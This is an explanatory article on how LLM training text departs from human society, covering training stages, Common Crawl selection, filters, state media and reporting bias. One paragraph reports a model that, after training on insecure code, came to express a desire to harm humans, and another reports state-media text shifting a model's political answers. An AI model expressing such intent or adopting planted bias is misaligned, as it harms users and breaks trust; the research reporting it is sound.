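# Why language models' training text does not match human society, and why they learn some facts better than others

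## How training text shapes what a model says

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the software picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions this way, including questions about taxes or religion.

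Models acquire these probabilities from a corpus, the text developers train them on. For current models, the corpus contains trillions of words, most of them from the web. Web text is not a representative sample of what people know or value, and models do not learn everything in it equally well. Researchers often find systematic differences between models' answers to moral and political questions and those of some group of people. A value mismatch is a systematic difference between the value judgements a model expresses and those of a stated population. Its causes are in dispute, and much of the dispute is about how models turn training text into output.

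### From corpus to assistant

Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software first splits the text into these tokens. In *Language Model Behavior*, Chang and Bergen (2023) show how "This is preposterous!" might become six tokens, with the last word split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous". A model's vocabulary generally contains between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model receives a passage from the corpus and computes probabilities for the next token. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (millions or billions of numbers) to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the actual next token serves as the correct answer. Most of the passages are web pages that developers selected by filtering archives such as Common Crawl. This stage produces a base model, which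 continues documents of any sort.

Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller set of selected or synthetic documents, often mathematics, code and text in the form of instructions. The term is recent, and *OctoThinker* (2025) reportedly traces it to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. It has no standard definition, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining.

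Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually by several methods in sequence. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example requests paired with good responses, still by predicting the next token. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same request, in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores may come from a prediction of what human raters would prefer or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a type of reinforcement learning, compares the scores of several sampled answers to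 the same request, so it provides little training signal when the answers all agree. The order of methods varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning for the open model OLMo 2, but SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage for Apertus 1.5.

The stages of training differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pre-training, 100 billion in midtraining and another 50 to 100 billion from long documents. These three stages took about 47 days for the larger model, while post-training took nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. Almost all the text a model processes in training therefore belongs to pre-training. Post-training may still have more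 influence on the model's answers, because it comes last and works directly on how the model responds to people.

### What next-token training converges on

The quantity that pre-training minimises is the average next-token loss. For a passage of T tokens, Jurafsky and Martin write it in a form equivalent to

L = (1/T) Σ −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

where the sum runs over every position in the passage. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 1, the loss at that position is 0; at a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6 (in natural logarithms).

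If the same preceding text, c, occurs in many places in the corpus, and token w comes next in a fraction f(w|c) of them, the average loss over those places is −Σ f(w|c) log p(w|c), summed over the possible tokens, where p(w|c) is the probability the model gives to w. This loss is the sum of the entropy of f, which depends only on the corpus, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between f and p, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus frequencies and is zero only when p equals f. The model with the lowest possible loss therefore reproduces the corpus's conditional frequencies exactly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about whole documents: the optimal base model "matches the training distribution", though reaching it would take a prohibitive amount of data. The loss formula has no term for how many people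 hold a belief or whether it is true.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Of the passages in the corpus that answer it, 70% give A, while 40% of the population believes A. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average loss on these passages is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The slope of this loss, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7, so a model that minimizes the loss gives A a probability of 0.7 and has a loss of 0.611. A model that started at the population's figure of 0.4 would have a loss of 0.795, and further training would move its probability towards the corpus's figure of 0.7.

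The figure of 0.7 applies when the prompt gives no hint of where the answer will appear. The frequencies are conditional on all the preceding text, so if medical sites nearly always say A and discussion forums are evenly divided, a prompt that reads like a forum post lowers the probability of A. Developers can also set a "temperature" that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software picks a word. At a temperature of 0.5, A comes up about 84% of the time instead of 70%. If the software always picks the most likely answer, it never outputs B, even though 60% of people believe B and the model still assigns it a probability of 0.3.

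In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how closely models follow the frequencies in their training text. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct derivation and once with a wrong one. A model that matched frequencies would split its probability evenly between the two. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the correct version received between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model, and the figures were closer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only completions of equal length. When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, put 59% on the correct version. Training can thus favour an answer that follows a pattern over answers that don't. Opinions on a contested question are rarely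 random errors, so the consistent rule is the closer analogy. The models matched frequencies closely in that case, although they favoured the correct version over one false rule of a different design. Small models trained on mathematics are also only indirect evidence about how a large model learns politics.

### Facts, values and behaviour

A corpus can differ from society in which facts it contains, in which values its passages express, and in how the people in it behave. It can easily differ in one of these ways without differing in the others. A shelf of crime novels may describe police procedure accurately and condemn murder throughout, yet contain more murders than any town has ever had. A model that learned only from those novels would learn accurate facts and ordinary values, but it would overestimate how likely people are to commit murder.

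A model learns both facts and social associations by predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of sentences with the last word missing. A model can learn a fact about Virginia Woolf from completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". If "he" follows "The professor said that" often enough, the model can also come to associate professors with men, even if no sentence in the corpus states that association.

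*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives another reason why behaviour in text matters. It argues that a base model learns to simulate the people and characters in documents in order to predict the text well. In one of its examples, a base model completes a story about David, whose former colleague Linda wants him to recommend her for a job he also wants. He writes her a lukewarm reference. Predicting this takes some account of what people in David's position do, which is not the same as what anyone thinks he ought to do. On this view, post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from those the model learned to simulate in pre-training. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

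Experiments suggest that facts, values and behaviour interact inside a model. After training on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, a model told to respond as Pangolin did so in German, even though it had no examples of German replies to copy. In another experiment, a model trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests came to express a desire to harm humans. This did not happen when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request does not suggest bad character. If pre-training works in a similar way, a corpus could shift the values a model expresses even if no text in it states those values.

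### Which society

Researchers cannot determine the size or direction of a mismatch between a model and "society" until they name a target population, meaning the people whose knowledge or values serve as the standard. The 40% in the example has to be a share of a specific group, such as the adults of one country in one year. Among that country's graduates, the share might be 65%. The model that says A with probability 0.7 would then be 30 points too high for the country's adults and 5 points too high for its graduates, but 10 points too low for a group in which 80% believe A.

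*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares models with the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel on 59 questions about economic matters, first for the whole panel and then for six groups within it, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. Pew collected the answers in 2019, but the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, so some of the difference between the models' answers and the panel's may be due to changes in American opinion over those years.

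A population of texts also differs from a population of people. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) defines a corpus as a sample from a population of texts, delimited by who produced them, in what setting and when. It traces many failures of language models to a gap between the variety of language a model is supposed to represent, called the "target variety", and the variety its corpus actually represents. A prolific blogger can contribute thousands of texts to such a population, while a person who never writes contributes none, so even a perfect sample of written English would not give the opinions of English speakers in their true proportions. Correcting the proportions would not satisfy everyone either, because a society may aspire to better than its own average. Grieve and colleagues point out that a model trained on a socially balanced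 corpus would still produce some racist text, because some English texts are racist.

### Four explanations of value mismatch

A deployed assistant's answers can differ from those of a stated target population for four reasons. The training text may over-represent some people's judgements, and the model may reproduce that skew. The text may contain a wider range of knowledge and views than the model retains, because the model learns some of it far better than the rest. Post-training may cause the difference, because developers choose the examples, preferences and scores that determine how the assistant answers. Finally, the difference may be a measurement error caused by the wording of the question, the form of the prompt or the scoring method, and a better test would not show it.

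All four can be partly true of the same answer. In the example, 40% of people hold belief A, but 70% of the passages in the corpus express it. If the model learned those passages somewhat better than the ones for B, its probability for A might rise to 0.75. Post-training might then raise it to 0.9, and a test that records only the most likely answer would give a result of 100%. The researcher cannot tell from the size of the resulting 60-point gap how much each step contributed.

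Post-training can enlarge an imbalance in this way. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions with answers from two opposed groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, varying one group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. On the questions covered in training, the models leaned towards the larger group by more than its share of the data. This happened with SFT alone and with every combination of SFT, DPO and GRPO that they tried, though the effect was smallest when GRPO came last. SFT uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, so its result is also a reason for caution about assuming that pre-training reproduces the frequencies in its data, as an ideal learner would. However, the training data in this study contained only opinion questions, and ordinary post-training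 data are very different. It is also hard to establish from outside what developers aim for in practice. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documentation of six model families and found that all of them declared the same aims of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, often with no clear account of who had chosen them.

Post-training can make a model better at estimating the spread of American opinion but worse at reproducing it, so a comparison of models can depend on which ability is measured. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model before and after post-training. When they had each version answer as individual respondents and added up the replies, about 27% of the base model's answers would have had to change to match the human distribution in the Pew results, compared with 43% for the post-trained model. When they asked each version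 to estimate how the public had answered, the error was 22% for the base model and 19% for the post-trained one.

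## Whose writing gets into the training text

A person's writing reaches a training corpus only if the person is online and publishes on an open web page, a crawler fetches the page, and the developers' filters keep it. Each step favours some people over others, and the effects multiply. The main argument that value mismatch starts in the corpus rests on this sequence. Researchers have good figures for internet access but know much less about who writes the pages and whose pages pass the filters.

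### Who is online and who writes

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people now use the internet and 2 billion do not. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The gaps are smaller between cities and the countryside (82% and 63%), between people aged 15 to 24 and everyone else (86% and 74%), and between men and women (79% and 74%). These gaps have been narrowing, but developers train on archives that go back more than a decade, so much of the text dates from when poorer populations were even less connected.

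Many internet users only read, watch videos and send private messages, so they write nothing that a crawler could collect. ITU's figures do not separate them from people who publish. ITU reports that a mobile broadband subscription in a high-income country carries about 20 GB of data a month, roughly six times as much as in a low-income country. This suggests a gap in use as well as access, but video probably accounts for most of the traffic, so data volume is a poor guide to how much people write.

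Much public web text also comes from people writing for a business or an institution. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the domains in the web archive Common Crawl by how many other well-linked domains link to them. The lowest-ranked 99% of domains hold about 70% of the pages with a usable amount of text. These domains belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, including a Swedish rabbit breeder, a German hair salon and an Elks Lodge in Florida. Most of the remaining pages come from universities, news outlets, government bodies and established companies. People with something to sell or announce probably write far more of this text than their share of the population would suggest, and the websites they write for work may contain nothing about their politics.

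### Which languages the pages are in

Language is the easiest of these differences to measure. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose monthly archives supply the web text for most training corpora, detects the primary language of each HTML page it fetches and publishes each language's share of pages. English accounted for 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). More than 1.5 billion people speak English, according to *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026). Gujarati, with about 65.5 million native speakers, accounted for 0.0127% of pages in the August crawl, and Amharic, with about 35 million, accounted for 0.0046%. The Gujarati and Amharic figures come from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report that takes the page shares from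 Common Crawl's official statistics and the speaker numbers from Wikipedia.

The October 2026 crawl contained 2.16 billion pages. At that size, these shares would amount to one English page for every 1.7 speakers, one Gujarati page for every 240 and one Amharic page for every 350. The English count includes second-language speakers, while the other two cover only native speakers, so counting speakers the same way for all three would widen the gap.

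English is not the only over-represented language. The table below uses figures from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) and adds the ratio of the two shares.

| Language | Common Crawl pages (%) | World speakers (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
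| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Japanese and German have more web pages per speaker than English does. Both are spoken mainly in rich countries where nearly everyone is online. Chinese has about as many pages as German but nine times as many speakers.

These shares count pages, which vary in length, so they are not shares of the tokens a model trains on. Burkert and colleagues think the shares probably undercount languages in non-Latin scripts, which would include Gujarati and Amharic. Other methods give very different results for the web as a whole. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) puts it at only 22% of pages on the million most visited sites, using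 a detector designed to handle sites that publish in several languages. If that is right, English is only slightly overrepresented on popular web pages relative to its number of speakers. But developers train on what the crawler fetched, so the Common Crawl figures matter more for a training corpus.

A language's share of the text is also an imperfect measure of its speakers' share. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but little web text, which Burkert and colleagues attribute to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. Filipinos who post in English are still represented in the corpus, but language statistics don't distinguish them from other English speakers. Developers can shift the balance further when they choose the mix of training data. Among older models, English made up about 93% of the training data for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2, according to *How Does "English (US)"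 Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026).

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Each monthly crawl covers two to three billion addresses, a fraction of the web. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, describe how their colleagues at the Common Crawl Foundation select them. The software ranks the addresses already in its database by harmonic centrality, which measures how easily someone could reach a site by following links from other sites. The operators also set a "host budget", which limits how many pages the crawler takes from one site, and cutoffs for deleting addresses from the database. Later filters cannot recover pages that the crawler never fetched.

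To calculate a site's harmonic centrality, the software finds the shortest chain of links to it from every other site and adds up 1/d, where d is the number of links in the chain. If 100 sites link to it directly and another 1,000 are two links away, the score is 100 + 1,000/2 = 600. A site that no other site links to scores zero, however many people visit it. The measure therefore favors newspapers and universities over a new forum in a language with few other websites to link to it.

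Paris and colleagues model the result as a stable core of well-linked domains, which every crawl covers, and a changing remainder, which each crawl covers only in part. The core therefore makes up a larger share of the crawl than of the web. In a hypothetical example, if the core is 10% of the web and the crawler reaches 30% of everything else, the core makes up 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), or 27%, of the crawl.

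Common Crawl tries to make every monthly archive "a representative and diverse sample" of the web. The starting points for one earlier crawl included the homepages of the 60 million top hosts and domains, and 2 million pages in 130 less-represented languages. In December 2024, Common Crawl began asking speakers of languages other than English to submit addresses of sites it should visit. *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeats the researcher Stefan Baack's warning that the archive is not a representative sample of the web. A representative sample of web pages would still not be a representative sample of people.

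### Who blocks crawlers, and what remains

Site owners can also keep their sites out of the sample. A file called robots.txt lists the parts of a site that crawlers should not fetch, and Common Crawl obeys it. Owners can also use an Opt-Out Registry that Common Crawl launched in 2025, according to its executive director (Skrenta 2026, *Q2 2026 Update*). Common Crawl says that highly ranked domains "tend to be underrepresented" because of robots.txt and the limits on how heavily its crawler may load a server. Blocking therefore offsets some of the advantage that well-linked sites have. It also changes the mix of sites, because owners differ in their reasons to block. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions may lose income if others reuse its articles, while a government that wants to spread its message has good reason to let crawlers in.

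State media show how large the effect can be. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the existing FineWeb corpora, built from Common Crawl, for news outlets that governments own, operate or heavily influence. This definition includes both the BBC and Russia's RT, so they separated editorially independent outlets from government-controlled ones. In the English corpus, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The first big shift came in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. The second began in late 2024 because independent publishers opted out of web crawlers. Their pages fell several-fold, while those of controlled outlets changed far less.

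The 93% is a share of all state media, a small category that fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. These figures imply that pages from controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of the English corpus to 0.18%, while pages from independent ones fell from 0.22% to 0.01%. The controlled share therefore rose mostly because independent public media nearly disappeared from the corpus. Li and colleagues also applied the 2025 classification of outlets to every year, although some outlets changed status in between, notably the parent agency of Voice of America. With the 2022 classification, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

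In languages with little web text, state media can supply a much larger share of it. They account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages in the multilingual corpus, and in both languages about 60% of those state media pages come from controlled outlets. Public broadcasters with editorial independence supply similar proportions of the pages in Māori and Scottish Gaelic. State media account for only 0.2% of Chinese pages because there is so much other Chinese text.

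*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested whether such text alters a model's answers. The researchers compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 1.64% matched, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia, and the rate rose as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The researchers then continued pre-training an open model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to Chinese prompts about China's leaders and politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

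This is good evidence that training text can change a model's political answers. It is weaker evidence of how much state media change them in ordinary training, where they are mixed with a vast amount of other text rather than concentrated at the end. For commercial models, Waight and colleagues had to rely on comparing answers across languages. In 75.3% of cases, human raters found the answer to a Chinese prompt more favourable to China's institutions and leaders than the answer to its English equivalent. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free. Other differences between the training texts in each language could contribute to both results.

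Li and colleagues gave models documents to consult while answering questions about territorial disputes. When the documents came from a country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims, and English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect. The experiment tested text that models read while answering, so it does not show what they learned in training.

### Pages written by AI

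Language models write or edit a growing share of the web. Visokay and colleagues ran AI-detection software on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 Common Crawl archives, dating from January 2019 to August 2026. Such software can mistake human text for AI text and the reverse, so the researchers estimated its error rates from texts of known origin and from pages that predate modern chatbots, then corrected for them. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. That share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

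The increase is uneven. AI text appears on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked domains and 11.6% of pages from the most central ones, and it is more common in English than in other languages. AI text is therefore most common on small business and personal sites, where ordinary people are most likely to publish. People who use a chatbot to tidy up their writing may still be expressing their own views. But when a model writes the whole page, its developers' choices about tone and values can enter the next model's training text, and the page's author doesn't correspond to any survey population. Crawled pages are filtered before training, so the share of AI text in a finished training set may be higher or lower than 24%.

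### How quality filters work and what they remove

Developers discard most of what Common Crawl fetches. Their software typically extracts the main text of each page, identifies its language, deletes duplicates and applies simple rules to remove spam and broken text. Many pipelines then use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page. Developers train it on examples of text they consider good and on ordinary web pages, and it learns which words and patterns distinguish the two. They keep the pages that score above a threshold, so their choice of good examples determines what counts as quality.

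Early audits found that these filters removed some groups' writing much more than others'. C4, which Google researchers built from a 2019 crawl, excluded every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that this filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% of those in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation.

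Classifiers can have similar effects without a list of forbidden words. OpenAI trained GPT-3's classifier to recognise text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues built a copy and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, better educated and more urban areas. News sources with better records of accuracy did not reliably score higher.

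For *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues collected self-descriptions from the "about" pages of around 10 million websites, extracted people's interests, occupations and locations, and compared which pages ten filters would keep or remove. Some quality classifiers in effect filtered by topic, favouring pages on the same subjects as their reference texts. Language detectors misclassified some English pages from particular parts of the world as non-English, which would exclude their authors before any quality check.

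Developers have since changed what they select for. FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 subset of FineWeb, contains the pages that a classifier scored at least 3 on a scale of 0 to 5 for educational value, about 8% of the original. Its developers trained the classifier on a language model's ratings of several hundred thousand pages, with school teaching as the standard. DCLM, also from 2024, kept the top tenth of pages, using a filter whose positive examples were a collection of instructions with answers, mostly written by language models, and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Both teams judged their filters mainly by how well models trained on the filtered text did on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

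Pages that teach or explain do well under these standards. A diary or a quarrel on a neighbourhood forum is likely to do badly, although it may reveal more about what people value. This is an inference from the selection criteria, since the three audits predate both corpora. Filtering also differs by language. For its multilingual model, *Apertus* (2025) kept only the highest-quality 10% or 33% of documents in 20 well-represented languages, including Russian, Chinese and Arabic, and took a random sample in all the others.

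### American English in the finished corpora

Nayeem and Rafiei measured the balance of American and British English in six pre-training corpora. They compiled 1,813 pairs of equivalent spellings and words and counted how often each form occurred. American spellings made up 75% of the total in C4, 77% in RefinedWeb (another filtered web corpus), and 87% in a collection of books. Wikipedia had the lowest share, 73%. American vocabulary was less dominant, at 61% to 75%. The researchers also classified text by comparing short phrases with their frequencies in American and British books. This method correctly identified whether news passages were American or British 93% of the time, and it classed 72% to 80% of the material in the six corpora as closer to American English.

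Americans make up less than a quarter of the world's estimated 1.5 billion English speakers, and British conventions are standard in schools and government in India, Nigeria, Australia and other countries, so the corpora favour American forms. This doesn't mean that Americans wrote three-quarters of the text, because many people who learn English as a foreign language use American spelling, as does much software. Wikipedia uses American forms nearly as often as the web corpora do, so the audit gives no reason to think that web filters are the main cause of the imbalance.

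### How the steps multiply

A simple calculation shows how moderate differences at each step can produce an extreme result. A population's share of the corpus is proportional to

people × share online × pages per user × share of pages crawled × share of crawled pages kept.

According to the ITU, 93% of people in high-income countries have internet access, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Suppose two populations have these access rates. The other inputs to this example, including equal population sizes, are invented. Each internet user in the richer population publishes 10 pages, a crawler fetches 50% of them, and filters keep 20% of what it fetches. Each user in the poorer population publishes 4 pages, the crawler fetches 40%, and filters keep 10%. The corpus then contains 0.93 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.93 pages per person from the richer population and 0.32 × 4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.0512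 from the poorer one, or about 95% and 5% of the total.

| After this step | Richer population (%) | Poorer population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal populations | 50 | 50 |
| Internet access | 74 | 26 |
| Pages per user | 88 | 12 |
| Crawling | 90 | 10 |
| Filtering | 95 | 5 |

Equal internet access alone would not fix the sample, because the richer population would still supply 86% of the text. The factors behind this figure are invented, though, and could be too high or too low. Nobody has measured all of them for the same two populations.

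### Whether skewed authors mean skewed values

An unrepresentative set of authors can still express representative values. A Norwegian and a Malawian may both think that parents should care for their children and that stealing is wrong, and a corpus that contains only the Norwegian's pages would still represent those values accurately.

The two populations above show when this reply works. Suppose that 60% of the richer population and 40% of the poorer one hold some belief, and that their pages express it at the same rates. The true figure for everyone is 50%, but the corpus figure is 0.948 × 60 + 0.052 × 40, or 59%. The error equals the amount by which the richer population's share of the corpus exceeds its share of people (here about 45 percentage points), multiplied by the difference between the two populations' rates of belief. A difference of 20 points gives an error of 9 points, while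 a difference of 4 points gives an error of less than 2. If the populations agree, there is no error, even when one supplies 95% of the corpus. The argument from skewed authorship is therefore strong for questions on which societies differ widely, such as the place of religion in politics, and weak for values that almost everyone shares. It also depends on beliefs appearing in text in proportion to how many people hold them, which reporting bias makes doubtful.

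Some disagreements turn out to be about facts rather than values. Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora*, used language models to extract claims and judgements from interviews with mothers in India about whether to feed newborns colostrum (the first breast milk) or cow's milk. The interviews on each side supported the view that mother's milk is healthy, but differed on whether colostrum is healthy or is dirty and causes fever. A corpus that left out one side would misrepresent what people believe about colostrum, but it might still accurately represent their wish for a healthy baby.

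Researchers would have to measure the values in training text to settle how far the reply holds, and they have rarely done so. Friedman and colleagues tried their method on 50 interview documents and 100 comments that they had GPT-4 write, and left training data for future work. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) came closer in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which they call the first general study to link the composition of training data directly to models' political behaviour. They drew random samples of English documents from four corpora used to train the open models Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

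Only about 5% of the documents leaned left or right. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, by 1.77 to 1 in Olmo 3's main pre-training data and 2.55 to 1 in The Pile, the older collection used to train Pythia. The classifiers missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in validation tests, so the true imbalance may be somewhat larger. On eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in the documents correlated strongly with the models' stances (r = 0.88). One would expect this if models picked up opinions from the text, but a correlation over so few issues cannot establish the cause.

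The study also gives some reason to doubt that filtering has much effect on political values. Olmo 3's midtraining data was selected more strictly for quality than its main corpus, but the ratio was almost the same, at 1.66 to 1. Positions on the eight issues were also very similar across corpora that different teams had built from different material. Filters may remove many people's writing without much changing the political balance of what remains, at least between left and right. A ratio of 1.77 to 1 does not by itself show a mismatch with any society, because it is a ratio of documents whose writers live in many countries. Ceron and colleagues also tested their left-right labels only on American news articles and a small set of web documents. For most other values, including those on religion, family and authority, there is no comparable count of what the training text expresses.

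## What people know and value but do not write down

People mostly write what they expect readers not to know already or to find interesting. A corpus would therefore misrepresent what people know and value even if everyone on Earth wrote the same number of pages and no gaps in internet access, crawling or filtering kept any of them out.

### Why the obvious goes unstated

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) use "reporting bias" to mean a difference between reality and its description in text. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, so a program that treated these counts as real frequencies would estimate that people murder about four times as often as they breathe. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time".

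For crashes, they could set the counts beside official statistics. The last column of this table divides the mentions by the crashes.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The ratios are rough because the text also mentions crashes in other countries and years, but those for planes and cars still differ by a factor of about 18,000.

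Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. The first is that people leave out what the listener can assume, because, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that "green banana" is more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books, because a reader will assume that a banana is yellow unless told otherwise. The second reason is that people prefer to talk about what interests them. Few people would report a scratch on someone's left arm, even though it is unusual, while many mention brown hair, which is common, because they care about how people look.

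A model that minimised its training loss would reproduce these frequencies, so it would give "green" a higher probability than "yellow" directly before "banana". But after "most bananas are", the next word is probably "yellow" in nearly every text. The same model could therefore describe bananas oddly in a story and still answer a direct question about them correctly.

### Values that appear when someone breaks or disputes them

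Gordon and Van Durme wrote about facts, but their reasoning also applies to values. People rarely write that they waited their turn in a shop, and they may well complain online when someone pushes in. These complaints make pushing in seem more common than it is, but they also show that people disapprove of it, so a model could learn the norm correctly while overestimating how often people break it. *Morality in the anthropocene* reports that people feel more outrage at immoral acts they learn about online than at those they witness in person, which suggests that the online cases are more extreme.

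Reporting bias can also distort the apparent balance of opinion on a disputed norm. Suppose a society has 1,000 people who each write 100 pages. The 950 who accept the norm mention it on one page in 1,000, since they take it for granted, and the 50 who reject it argue against it on one page in 50. The corpus then contains 95 pages in favour of the norm and 100 against. These rates are invented, but they show how 5% of people could write 51% of the text on a subject even when everyone writes the same amount overall.

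People rarely write down some of what they know. Gordon and Van Durme point to things people learn before they can speak or by handling objects, such as the fact that you can't grab something out of reach. Practical skills are often only partly written down. A baker can feel when dough is ready but may write only "knead until smooth" in the recipe. Knowledge that people pass on by word of mouth, such as how a village settles a quarrel over land, enters a corpus only if someone writes it down, and that person may be a visitor who misunderstands it. Researchers can't easily measure what a corpus lacks in these areas, because there is no text to count.

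People who ask strangers for marriage advice usually have troubled marriages, and contented couples have little reason to post. What people say in public also depends on the possible consequences. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) cites Timur Kuran's theory that speakers weigh their personal interests and need to be honest against the effect on their reputation. A manager may write a post praising parental leave and then not promote the employees who take it. The corpus would contain the post but probably no record of the promotion decisions.

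People make similar mistakes about their own society. Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when members of a group systematically misjudge their peers' attitudes and private behaviour, according to *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023). If most people privately doubt a norm but defend it in public, a model trained on their public writing would learn that they support it. A survey might not reveal the error, since some respondents give the answer they think is respectable.

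### A few people write most of the posts

Even among people who are online, some write far more than others. *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (University of Bath, 2026) reports that 10% of users produce more than 90% of political content online. In Yang, Young and Vela's *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*, a PBS interview from October 2024, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel said that people with extreme beliefs post by far the most, so readers overestimate how extreme the average person is. Van Bavel developed this "funhouse mirror" argument with Robertson and del Rosario.

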